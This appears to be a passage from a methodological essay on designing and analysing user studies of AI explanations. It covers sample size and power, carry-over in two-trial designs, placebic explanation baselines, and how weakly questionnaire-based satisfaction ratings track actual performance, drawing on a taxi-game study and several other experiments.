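The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold of 0.05, and 0.84, for 80% power. In the taxi game, the standard deviation of the differences in points is 4.39 × √28, or about 23.2. To detect a benefit of 8 points, researchers would need (2.8 × 23.2 / 8)², or about 66, participants. Correcting for the fact that the standard deviation is estimated raises this to about 68.

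If ADESSE really adds 8 points, an experiment with 28 players has a power of only about 42%, so it would miss the significance threshold more often than not. Even 68 players may be too few, because the 8-point estimate is uncertain. Halving the effect quadruples the number of players needed, so if the real benefit is 4 points, the experiment needs nearly 270.

A higher correlation between a player's two scores would reduce the number of players needed. In the simulator that Schleibaum and colleagues built, each episode starts in a random cell at a random time. If the trials did too, a player may have had a lucky start in only one of them. Giving each player the same starting cell, hour and demand in both trials would make this luck affect both scores, so it would cancel in the difference between them, as skill does. If r rose to 0.5 and the standard deviations stayed the same, about 34 players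 would be enough to detect an 8-point benefit.

Matching raises r only if the episodes vary from player to player. If everyone plays the same two episodes, luck no longer creates differences between players, so the gain comes from smaller standard deviations instead.

But identical episodes would let players remember the answers. Someone who found three passengers near the park in the first trial could go back there in the second. Players might also remember more after seeing ADESSE, which draws attention to good moves all over the city, so the carry-over would depend on which explanation came first. Pairs of different but equally difficult episodes would be better. Researchers could have the adviser play many episodes alone, pair those in which it earns similar totals, and randomly assign the episodes in each pair to the two explanations.

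### Remedies for carry-over and their costs

Medical researchers try to prevent carry-over with a washout period, a break long enough for the first drug to leave the body. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, the statistician Stephen Senn concludes that adequate washout is the only defence. Washout is hard to achieve in game experiments, because a player who has learned where the passengers are won't forget it during a short break. Greenwald points out that separating treatments in time helps only if their effects are not permanent.

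Practice rounds are more useful because players who do most of their learning before the first measured trial have less left to learn from either explanation. For studies of skilled performance, Greenwald recommends that players practise until they stop improving and then go through the conditions in counterbalanced order. Ten practice trials of the taxi game, at the pace of the measured ones, would take about an hour and a half.

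A player who already knows the city has less to gain from an explanation, so an experiment with practised players could miss a benefit for beginners. Greenwald considers a between-subject design obligatory for studying effects on beginners.

Researchers who have already run a two-trial experiment can avoid carry-over by comparing only the first trials. In the taxi game, this would leave 14 players in each group. If scores and times in first trials vary as much as the published figures, the 95% interval for reward would extend 12 points on either side of the estimate instead of 9. For time, it would extend nearly 18 seconds instead of 10, so a difference of 14 seconds would no longer be significant. Detecting an 8-point benefit with 80% power from first trials alone would take about 125 players.

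Every two-trial study should publish its results separately for each order, which takes almost no extra work. The nicardipine trial, in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon (attacks that cut off blood flow to the fingers and toes), shows why. Patients who took the placebo first had on average 12 fewer attacks on the drug than on the placebo, but those who took the drug first had only 1 fewer. Bland reports that a formal test did not find significant carry-over (p = 0.55), although the obvious interpretation of this difference is that the drug was still working during the placebo weeks.

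Such tests need far more people than most of these experiments have. In the taxi game, a difference of 16 points between the two carry-overs would bias the reward result by 8 points, as much as the whole reported benefit. An observed difference of that size would still have fallen just short of significance.

In 1965 the statistician James Grizzle proposed testing for carry-over first and, if the test is significant, using only the first period. This became standard textbook advice, but Senn's *The AB/BA crossover* shows that it is unsafe. The carry-over test compares the total scores of the two order groups. Suppose that the explanations are equally good and there is no carry-over, but the better players happen to start with ADESSE. Their group will have higher totals, so the test may be significant anyway. The researcher then compares only first trials, where the same imbalance makes ADESSE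 look better. The procedure drops pairing when the groups are unbalanced, which is when pairing is most valuable.

Bland finds Senn's argument convincing and advises against the test, though he still recommends looking at the data by order. He adds that two treatments can have unequal carry-overs only if they differ in some way, so a significant result is still evidence of a difference, even if carry-over makes the estimate of its size unreliable. By this reasoning, the p-value of 0.007 for time is good evidence that the two explanations affect players differently, but the 14-second saving is less certain.

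Ho and Min suggest choosing the second condition at random as well as the first, so that some players get the same condition twice. Researchers could then compare players who all have the LIME maps in their second trial but saw different explanations in their first. But about half the players would never see both explanations, so they would provide no paired comparison.

Another option is to add a third trial that repeats the second condition, so that players go through either ADESSE, LIME, LIME or LIME, ADESSE, ADESSE. According to Penn State's statistics course notes, *15.5: Higher-order Carryover Effects*, carry-over from one trial to the next then cancels, but a third of any difference in effects that last for two trials remains. If players never forget what an explanation taught them, the extra trial reduces the bias only from half of the difference to a third. It also makes the session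 50% longer.

In 1973 the psychologist E. C. Poulton warned that exposure to other treatments often alters a treatment's effect, and that researchers should normally support within-subject designs with between-subject results. Greenwald replied that seeing only one treatment is also a context, and that the best design depends on the situation researchers want to learn about. List (2025) notes in *The Experimentalist Looks Within* that experimental economists have traditionally used between-subject designs. Ho and Min, citing work by Gary Charness and colleagues, acknowledge that observing the same person under several conditions suits some theories about individual choices. But they advise against within-subject designs for estimating average effects unless participants are scarce or expensive, as venture capitalists are.

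A between-subject experiment with long practice would be closer to real use, because a taxi company would presumably give its drivers one kind of explanation and keep it for months. It would need more participants, but people who can play a taxi game are not hard to find. Two counterbalanced trials are still reasonable for a first test on a small budget, as long as the researchers publish the results by trial order.

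Order becomes harder to manage with more conditions. Four conditions, such as no advice, a bare recommendation, LIME maps and ADESSE, have 24 possible orders. A Latin square reduces these to four, in which each condition appears once in every position. The simplest version, with the conditions labelled A to D, is ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. But B comes directly after A in three of these four orders, so any lingering effect of A would mainly affect B.

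Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to avoid this. In the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each condition directly follows each of the others exactly once. Such a design needs as many orders as conditions if the number of conditions is even, and twice as many if it is odd. It balances only the effect of the immediately preceding condition. Four taxi trials at the published pace would also take each player more than half an hour.

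## What the explanation is compared with

Players of the taxi game averaged 8 points more with ADESSE than with the LIME maps. That difference would have to be interpreted differently if the other trial had shown only the recommended cell, or no recommendation at all. The baseline determines what an experiment can test, and researchers can choose from five main baselines.

| Baseline | What a gain over it would show | What else could explain the gain |
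|---|---|---|
| No advice | Advice and explanation together help | The advice alone |
| Advice alone | Adding the explanation helps | The mere presence of an explanation |
| Advice with a placebic explanation | The content of the explanation helps | A placebo that makes people perform worse |
| Advice with a rival method | One display works better than the other | Any difference between the displays, or a rival that is worse than nothing |
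| Advice with the same facts in another format | The format matters | Differences in length or familiarity |

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but tells the user nothing new. For example, a taxi adviser might recommend a cell "because it is the best choice". Like a placebo in a drug trial, it lets researchers separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation at all.

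### Advice with and without an explanation

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested 300 people in six groups of 50. Three groups judged from a short description whether a person had a high income, and three judged whether a criminal defendant had reoffended. For each task, one group had no help, one saw an AI prediction, and one saw the prediction and a short rule explaining it. The AI was correct about 84% of the time on incomes and 69% on reoffending.

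In the income task, people who saw the prediction and the explanation were more accurate than people without help (p < 0.001), as were people who saw only the prediction (p < 0.01). The difference between these two groups was not significant (p = 0.28). In the reoffending task, there were no significant differences. The explanations did not raise the follow rate in either task. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only groups, one could reasonably but wrongly have inferred from their data that explanations improve decisions.

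They chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small benefit.

### Empty reasons at the copying machine

The idea of a placebic explanation comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard "because I have to make copies", and some heard "because I'm in a rush".

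When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. The empty reason therefore seemed to increase agreement only when the favour was small.

This experiment is weak evidence that any reason will do, though people often cite it as proof. Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, notes that the small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each, so the 33-point gap between no reason and the empty reason has a standard error of 14 points. When small and large favours are combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, an increase with a standard error of 11 points.

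In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), the psychologist Valerie Folkes found that people agreed less often when the experimenter didn't want to wait than when the experimenter felt sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Gelman recounts that Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the popular one.

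Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to AI advice in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. A mock-up nutrition app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

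Nobody in the group without an explanation chose the salad, but four people in each of the other two groups did. Trust ratings were also generally higher in both groups with explanations. With ten people per group, the difference in salad choices isn't strong evidence, because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as none against four about 9% of the time.

The placebo also had some content. It told users that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this promise rather than to the mere form of an explanation.

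Eiband and colleagues nevertheless made the sensible suggestion that experiments include a placebic baseline. If a researcher compares an explanation only with no explanation, any benefit might come from the psychological effect of being given a reason, which the placebic baseline helps to rule out.

### Chess puzzles

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used such a baseline to test whether explanations can teach people to play better. They recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked for workers who knew the rules of chess. The puzzles involved forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Each puzzle required two correct moves, with a reply by the computer in between.

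Players first had up to ten practice puzzles. After a wrong move, an AI assistant recommended the right one. The "no explanation" group saw only this recommendation, so it served as an advice-alone baseline. A second group also saw a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third group instead saw an informative explanation with the recommendation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations. Everyone then faced five test puzzles without the assistant.

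The score for a puzzle was

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

A player who made the two correct moves in 32 seconds scored 1/√64 = 0.125. Taking twice as long, or needing twice as many moves, lowers this to 0.088, so the score can't show whether an explanation made players more accurate or just faster. The score also doesn't match how players were paid. They lost a fifth of the bonus for a test puzzle with each mistake, but nothing for playing slowly if they finished within the time limit.

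To keep only genuine attempts, the researchers removed those that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This reduced the test data from 371 attempts by 97 people to 208 attempts by 70. But a player who learned nothing during practice is also more likely to give up or guess, so the filter may have removed some of the effect the researchers were looking for.

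| | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in test, before and after filtering | 29 → 20 | 31 → 25 | 37 → 25 |
| Share of test attempts kept | 57% | 56% | 56% |
| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

In the test, players who had practised with informative explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen placebic ones (p = 0.024). If all players had solved the puzzles without a mistake, the average scores would correspond to about 30 seconds per puzzle for the informative group and about 48 for the placebic group. The informative group did not score significantly higher than the group without explanations, although Shymanski and colleagues report that the difference was close to significant.

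According to the filtering figures, all three groups solved almost the same share of their test puzzles within the limits on time and mistakes. The informative explanations therefore seem to have made successful players more efficient without making success more common.

The p-values may also be too low. Shymanski and colleagues scored each puzzle separately, and they don't say whether their tests account for several scores coming from the same person. If the tests treated the 208 attempts as independent observations, they overstated the amount of evidence.

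Players also rated the practice, the assistant and the explanatory power of its messages, and the groups did not differ significantly on any of these ratings. The researchers had predicted that even placebic explanations would satisfy people more than none, and that people would notice the greater explanatory power of the informative ones. The results supported neither prediction. The abstract nevertheless presents the study as demonstrating that most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality.

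They suspect the screen design, which briefly blurred everything except the assistant's latest messages when an explanation appeared. The blurring may have annoyed players in both groups that received explanations and so lowered their ratings. It is a less convincing reason for the weak test results, because the group without explanations scored lowest during practice, when it was the only group playing without interruptions.

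### Social Security filing ages

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), published in December 2025, reports a larger experiment by the same researchers on a more practical question, when to claim a Social Security pension. Americans can start at any age from 62 to 70, and those who wait get larger monthly payments but fewer of them. Participants saw the details of a single person or a couple, including how long each would live, and chose claiming ages to maximise the total payout.

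The researchers recruited 189 people through Prolific, another online platform, and divided them into three groups of 63. Everyone had seven and a half minutes for ten practice cases and saw the best ages after each answer. One group saw nothing more, the second also saw a placebic explanation, and the third an informative one. For a person who should file at 70, the placebic explanation only restated that 70 gives the highest benefits in the long run. The informative explanation gave a reason, which was that the person will live a long time and should therefore wait for larger payments. Everyone then completed ten test cases without explanations, which required 18 choices in total.

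| Average error per choice, in years | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The informative group made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebic group (p = 0.0025), but its difference from the group without explanations was again not significant (p = 0.073). Participants also earned a bonus for each choice, which fell by a quarter for every year of error and reached zero at four years. The informative group earned significantly higher bonuses than both the placebic group (p = 0.0075) and the group without explanations (p = 0.036). The bonus treats all errors of four years or more alike, so whether the informative explanations beat the bare answers depends on whether larger errors should count as worse.

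The informative group was already ahead in practice. From practice to test, its average error fell by 0.43 years, compared with 0.36 in the group without explanations, a difference of less than a month. This difference may understate the benefit of the explanations, since what people read after the first practice case could already help them with the second. But there was no test before the explanations began, so the informative group may also have been slightly better from the start.

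This time the researchers also ran equivalence tests. They chose the largest difference they would consider negligible and checked whether the data ruled out anything larger. Satisfaction with the placebic and informative assistants was equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). For satisfaction with the practice section and for perceived explanatory power, the data established neither a difference nor equivalence.

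Shymanski and colleagues also found that placebic explanations and no explanation had equivalent effects on test errors, using a generous margin of half a year. The informative explanations reduced the average error by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation, so their benefit would also be negligible by that standard.

The researchers predicted in both experiments that placebic (empty) explanations would be more satisfying than none, but neither experiment showed this (p = 0.61 in the second). The comparison in the second experiment covers only satisfaction with the practice section, because the group without explanations had no assistant to rate.

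People's ratings of the practice section were more closely related to how well they did. Those who made smaller errors tended to be more satisfied with it (r = −0.39) and to think the explanations more powerful (r = −0.32). Satisfaction with the assistant was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). People gave these ratings after the test, which showed them the error and bonus for every choice, so doing well may have led them to give higher ratings.

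### Placebos that do harm

In both experiments, the group given placebic explanations had the worst average test result, although the difference from the group without explanations was not significant. If placebic explanations confuse or irritate people, a good explanation can beat them without being better than no explanation at all.

There is some evidence that poor explanations reduce people's trust in an AI. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

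Researchers also disagree about what a placebo should contain. Mohseni and colleagues (2018) suggest in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* that even randomly generated explanations could serve as a baseline. Shymanski and colleagues consider random or false explanations generally unsuitable, and their own placebos mostly restated facts participants already knew.

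*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) compared correct explanations with explanations written for a different case and with no explanation. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, estimated how far off a forecast of household electricity use was. They were right 48% of the time with the correct explanation, 46% with the mismatched one and 45% with none, and these differences were not significant. The models reported slightly more confidence with either explanation than with none, though the increase for the mismatched one narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

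A mismatched explanation looks just like a real one, with the same length and vocabulary, but it can mislead players. In the taxi game, a demand map from another hour of the day might send players to empty streets, and players with the real map would easily do better. A true but uninformative sentence would be a fairer placebo. The experiment should also include a group that receives only the recommendation, as in the Shymanski experiments.

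### The same facts in another format

To test whether presentation matters, researchers have to keep the facts constant. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) describes an online experiment that compared explanations of an optimisation program's output in pictures, rules and ordinary language. Each group saw one format and also did the task without explanations. The title gives the main result. If the round without explanations always came first, practice could account for part of the benefit of having them, but not for the similarity between the formats.

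In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), online workers on average found a search assistant's answers significantly more useful without explanations than with them. They found the answers equally useful on average with written and visual explanations, but gave higher usefulness ratings with visual explanations when the explanations were accurate, and with written ones when they were not.

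Lukassen and colleagues tested whether prose helps a judge who already has the numbers it describes, which were the influence of each input and the forecasting model's past errors. The prose did not help: accuracy was 39% with it and 42% without. To keep the facts constant, they deliberately had no condition with prose but without the numbers. The prose would have revealed some of those numbers, so the comparison would no longer have been about format.

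### Did ADESSE explain the advice or add to it?

The taxi experiment compared two methods that conveyed different facts. ADESSE's arrows and planned route add advice to the recommended cell, which players saw in both trials. Its demand map gives information about the task that a driver could use even without the adviser.

The LIME maps show how strongly each cell's data influenced the recommendation. They can't replace the demand map, because a cell could have a strong influence whether it has many passengers or hardly any. A player with ADESSE could ignore the recommendation, drive to a cell that looks promising on the demand map and pick up a fare. The extra points would then count in favour of the explanation, even though the player had neither followed the advice nor understood it better.

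The same difference affects the ratings. Two of the seven questionnaire statements were about whether the explanations provided all the information needed to decide and whether they helped the player know how to decide. ADESSE's extra information about demand gave it a built-in advantage on both. ADESSE also did better on helping players understand how the adviser computes its advice. The extra information doesn't explain that result so easily, because LIME is designed to show what influenced the advice.

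LIME is a well-known method, but beating it should be harder than beating a blank screen only if its explanations help people, and sometimes they don't. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which examines whether AI models can replace people in such experiments, reports human results for two tasks. In one, based on census data, people who saw an AI prediction with a LIME explanation were less accurate than people who saw neither. People who saw a prediction with two similar past cases were the most accurate, so the lower accuracy was probably due more to the explanation than to the prediction. In the other task, people did better with LIME and a prediction than with no help. Schleibaum and colleagues had low expectations of their LIME maps, so it is hard to call the maps a demanding baseline.

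A better defence is that providing useful information may be what an explanation is for. The purpose of a move is often where it leads, so showing the route is a natural way to explain it. The informative explanations in the chess and pension experiments also taught people facts that the placebic ones left out, and without those facts the explanations would have been pointless. A taxi company choosing between the two displays would care about the total effect, and little about whether drivers benefit from understanding the adviser or from seeing where the passengers are.

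Whether the demand map produced ADESSE's advantage matters for the broader claim by Schleibaum and colleagues that their findings show the critical role of explanations in AI-assisted decisions. To test that claim, researchers could make the demand map a permanent part of the game and give every player the recommended cell. They could then compare adding nothing, a true but uninformative sentence, the LIME maps, or ADESSE's arrows and route. If ADESSE's advantage disappeared, the demand map would probably have been responsible for it, and a taxi company could give its drivers that map without an adviser.

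## Satisfaction questionnaires and what they track

Players of the taxi game rated ADESSE above the LIME maps on all seven statements, so satisfaction is the clearest result of that experiment. The questionnaire measures how well people feel they understand. Several experiments have compared such ratings with what people could do, and the two often did not match.

### The origin of the scale

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the AI system. It distinguishes satisfaction from the goodness of an explanation, which other researchers can judge in advance without using the system. The paper's satisfaction scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly) after working with the system.

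Hoffman and colleagues drew seven attributes from earlier research on explanation and on trust in machines: understandability, a feeling of satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. They turned these into nine statements. At a meeting of AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the research agency of the US military, 35 people rated each statement as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Hoffman and colleagues dropped the statement that the explanation contained irrelevant details after many of the 35 found it confusing. It was the only statement where agreement meant a bad explanation.

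They summarised the answers in a ratio that runs from −1, if nobody approves of a statement, to +1, if everybody does. Groups of raters averaged between 0.43 and 0.60. Hoffman and colleagues describe the agreement as reasonably high, even though they cite 0.50 as the minimum and the raters with doctorates averaged less. They were also lenient in counting "useful but not essential" as approval.

Next, the researchers checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers from Hoffman's institute rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. Experts had written the good explanations, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, with irrelevant details and some false statements. Total scores averaged 42.75 for the good explanations and 30.00 for the bad ones (p < 0.08).

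Some of these figures can't be right. Eight statements rated up to 5 give at most 40 points, so the volunteers must have used a different version of the scale from the published one. The printed F = 0.455 would mean a p-value of about 0.5, but the averages and standard deviations fit F = 4.55 for two groups of four people, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

There is a similar problem with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related statements. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation of 0.71 between statements, but eight statements with that average correlation would normally have an alpha of about 0.95. They also don't make clear whose answers they analysed. The only data they had described by that point were the 35 judgements about which statements to keep, which don't measure anyone's satisfaction with an explanation.

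Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but their evidence is thin. It consists of approval from AI researchers and a test in which eight people rated either decent explanations or plainly bad ones. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the scale widely used but not psychometrically validated, which seems fair.

The scale in the later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), has only seven statements. It omits the statement about trust, although the list of attributes still includes trustworthiness. The section on the scale also leaves out the validation figures and adds a warning that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is patchy or wrong.

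Both versions of the questionnaire are in use. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses eight statements. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) uses the seven from the journal, but with a seven-point scale, and credits them to a different framework. Readers comparing "satisfaction" across papers should check the wording first.

### What the taxi players rated

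Schleibaum and colleagues changed the scale more than their description suggests.

| Topic | Satisfaction scale (2018) | Taxi questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | How the system works | How the adviser computes its advice |
| Satisfaction | The explanation is satisfying | The same |
| Detail | Sufficient | The same |
| Completeness | The explanation seems complete | It gives all the information needed to decide |
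| Use | It tells me how to use the system | It helps me know how to decide |
| Goals | It is useful to my goals | No statement |
| Accuracy | It shows how accurate the system is | It lets me know how reliable the adviser is |
| Trust | It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to | It lets me know how trustworthy the adviser is |

The taxi wording is much closer to another list in the 2018 report, the Explanation Goodness Checklist, which also uses phrases such as "sufficiently complete" and "actionable". Hoffman and colleagues meant that checklist for independent researchers, who answer yes or no about somebody else's explanation. Schleibaum and colleagues had players answer it on a five-point scale and called it the satisfaction scale.

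This hardly matters for most of the statements, because the two lists are very similar, but it does matter for the one about trust. A driver whose adviser is usually right needs to know which recommendations to refuse, and the original statement is about that. A player could agree with the taxi version after concluding that the adviser is fairly trustworthy overall, and still not know when to overrule it.

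### From agreement to a p-value

Agreement ratings are ordinal, meaning that their order is known but the distances between them are not. For example, the step from "agree somewhat" to "agree strongly" may not be as large as the step from "neutral" to "agree somewhat". Averages depend on the sizes of these steps. If two people rate one explanation 4 and 4, and another 3 and 5, both explanations average 4. If "agree strongly" were scored as 6 instead of 5, the second explanation would average 4.5.

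Researchers often prefer the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to a t-test for ratings, such as players' ratings of how satisfying they find each explanation.

| Player | ADESSE | LIME maps | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | +3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |

Players 4 and 5 tie for the smallest difference, so each gets 1.5, the average of ranks 1 and 2. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 13.5, and those of the negative differences to 1.5. The smaller sum, 1.5, is the test statistic W.

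If the explanations were equally satisfying, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the five signs would have 32 equally likely combinations. In three of these, the negative ranks add up to 1.5 or less, and in another three the positive ranks do. The p-value is therefore 6/32, or about 0.19. If all five players had preferred ADESSE, the p-value would still have been 2/32, or about 0.06, so this test cannot reach the 0.05 threshold with five people.

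The usual version of the test drops players who give both explanations the same rating, which happens often on a five-point scale. It also assumes that differences between ratings can be ranked by size, so a change from 1 to 3 counts as larger than a change from 4 to 5. Researchers who don't want to assume that can count how many players preferred each explanation.

The taxi experiment's seven significant Wilcoxon tests are probably not seven independent pieces of evidence, because people who like an explanation tend to rate it highly on everything. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) shows this pattern across 30 scenarios. Explanations that scored well on one quality, such as completeness, usually scored well on others, such as trust and feasibility.

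A standard formula gives an idea of how much seven overlapping ratings are worth. If k ratings all correlate with one another at r, their average is as precise as the average of

k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

unrelated ratings. Baer and colleagues found correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 between five statements from the scale. With r = 0.75, seven statements are worth 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.75), or about 1.3. Schleibaum and colleagues don't report the correlations in their data, but if they were similar, the seven results amount to little more than one result, which is that players liked ADESSE better. A single test on each player's average rating would have been enough.

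### Do satisfied users perform better?

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that a good and satisfying explanation gives users a better understanding of the AI, which in turn helps them trust it appropriately and perform well. In the journal version, they call this model deficient as an account of psychology.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of the link in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. People looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. Of the 102 people in the analysis, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 also saw explanations. For half of the meals, the explanation showed four similar meals that the AI had put in the same category, and for the rest it listed the main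 ingredients the AI had recognised.

People trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists than with the similar meals (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), and 63% preferred the lists. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals, the version they liked less, but only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists (p = 0.01).

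People with explanations found the AI more helpful than people who saw only recommendations, and they also answered more questions correctly (74% against 68%), so the ratings correctly favored giving explanations. They did not identify the better type of explanation, but this made little difference in the experiment. With an AI that is right three times out of four, the published figures give about 74% correct answers overall with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. The difference would matter more if the AI were often wrong or its errors had serious consequences.

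Preferences also changed with the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own, and 62% preferred the similar meals. So did 8 of 11 people who made their own decisions but had to think aloud. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people judge explanations differently when they have to study them closely. Questionnaire answers from people paying unusually close attention may therefore be a poor guide to what busy drivers would like.

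Each of these ratings came from a single statement about trust or helpfulness, whereas Baer and colleagues used five statements from the satisfaction scale. They showed 200 people line graphs with a coloured band marking the part that a simulated AI had supposedly used to sort each graph into class A or B. A peak in the right place meant A and a dip there meant B, but the graphs had many other peaks and dips. The band covered exactly the right part for one group and overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, everyone predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback.

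| Overlap with the right part | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

In the two groups with the worst explanations, well over a third of participants felt they understood the AI, although they could barely predict it (guessing would give 50%). Even in the group with perfect explanations, 59% said they understood, but only 14 of 51 people could describe the pattern correctly.

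Averaged over the four groups, the correlation between each of the five ratings and prediction accuracy was at most 0.24. With perfect explanations, the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43. Even at 0.43, a rating accounted for only about 18% of the variation in accuracy.

The low average overstates the questionnaire's failure. In the 70% and 55% groups, nearly everyone was guessing. Luck alone over 20 graphs would produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figures were 13 and 12.5, so there was hardly any difference in skill for the ratings to reflect. The 85% group is better evidence against the ratings, because accuracy there varied much more than luck would explain, with a standard deviation of 18 points, and most of the correlations were still near zero.

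*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) is the closest comparison with the taxi game. Kraus and Feng also worked on ADESSE, and the experiment has the same within-subject design and seven rating topics. Twenty people studied summaries of how a team of robots divides up its tasks. The new summary combined all the robots in one table, with rules about which task must come first, while the baseline used a separate flowchart for each robot. After each kind of summary, participants answered six questions, such as whether one task must always precede another.

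Participants answered an average of 4.25 questions correctly with the new summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts (p ≤ 0.01). But of the seven ratings, only completeness was significantly higher for the new summary (p ≤ 0.04), and with seven tests, one such result could easily be due to chance. The published test statistics also suggest that only about 13 of the 20 participants rated the two summaries differently for completeness. The lack of a clearer difference in ratings is more surprising because participants learned how many questions they had answered correctly before they rated anything. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked the flowcharts because they were used to them.

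A second experiment, with 21 people, tested written answers to questions such as why a robot had not done a task. Correct answers rose far more than in the first experiment, and all seven ratings rose too. Perhaps people notice a benefit only when it is large. Two small experiments with different kinds of explanation can't settle that, and the first, with 20 people, could have missed a real but modest preference.

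Similarly, people in the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues were about equally satisfied with the assistant whether its explanations were informative or empty.

### Rating one explanation after seeing another

Whether participants see one explanation or two affects what their ratings mean. Someone who has seen only five LIME maps has nothing to compare them with when judging whether they are "sufficiently detailed", and another player may apply a different standard. This makes ratings from separate groups noisy, and it means poor explanations can receive decent scores. The people in Baer's 55% group could not know that a better-placed band existed. If a study aims to find out which of two displays people prefer, it makes sense to show them both.

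Having the same player rate both explanations can also exaggerate the difference between them. In a contrast effect, a mediocre explanation looks worse after a good one than it would alone, and a good one looks better after a mediocre one. A taxi player who sees ADESSE's single map first and then five saliency maps may base the second rating as much on the change as on the maps themselves. The gap in ratings would then be larger than the gap between two groups of players who each saw only one display.

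Seeing both displays can also reveal the hypothesis. ADESSE's display was so much more elaborate than the LIME maps that participants could easily have guessed which one the researchers had built. Participants who guess may give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is more likely to affect ratings than points, because participants can click "strongly agree" without making the better moves needed to earn extra fares.

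The robot experiment is some evidence that contrast and demand effects don't guarantee high ratings for a new display. Its participants also saw both displays, could presumably guess which was new, and had even learned their scores, yet they barely preferred the new one. These effects could still have inflated the ratings in the taxi game, where the baseline was clumsier.

Researchers can deal with contrast as they do with carry-over, by comparing only the ratings people give before they see the second display. To limit demand effects, they can give both displays neutral names, make them look equally finished, and ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about.

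A study can also do without comparisons and ratings. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) gave each participant only one of three kinds of AI assistance for estimating house prices. They analysed the reasons participants wrote for each answer to find out how people used the assistance. This takes much longer than averaging seven numbers, but a written reason shows whether the participant used the explanation.

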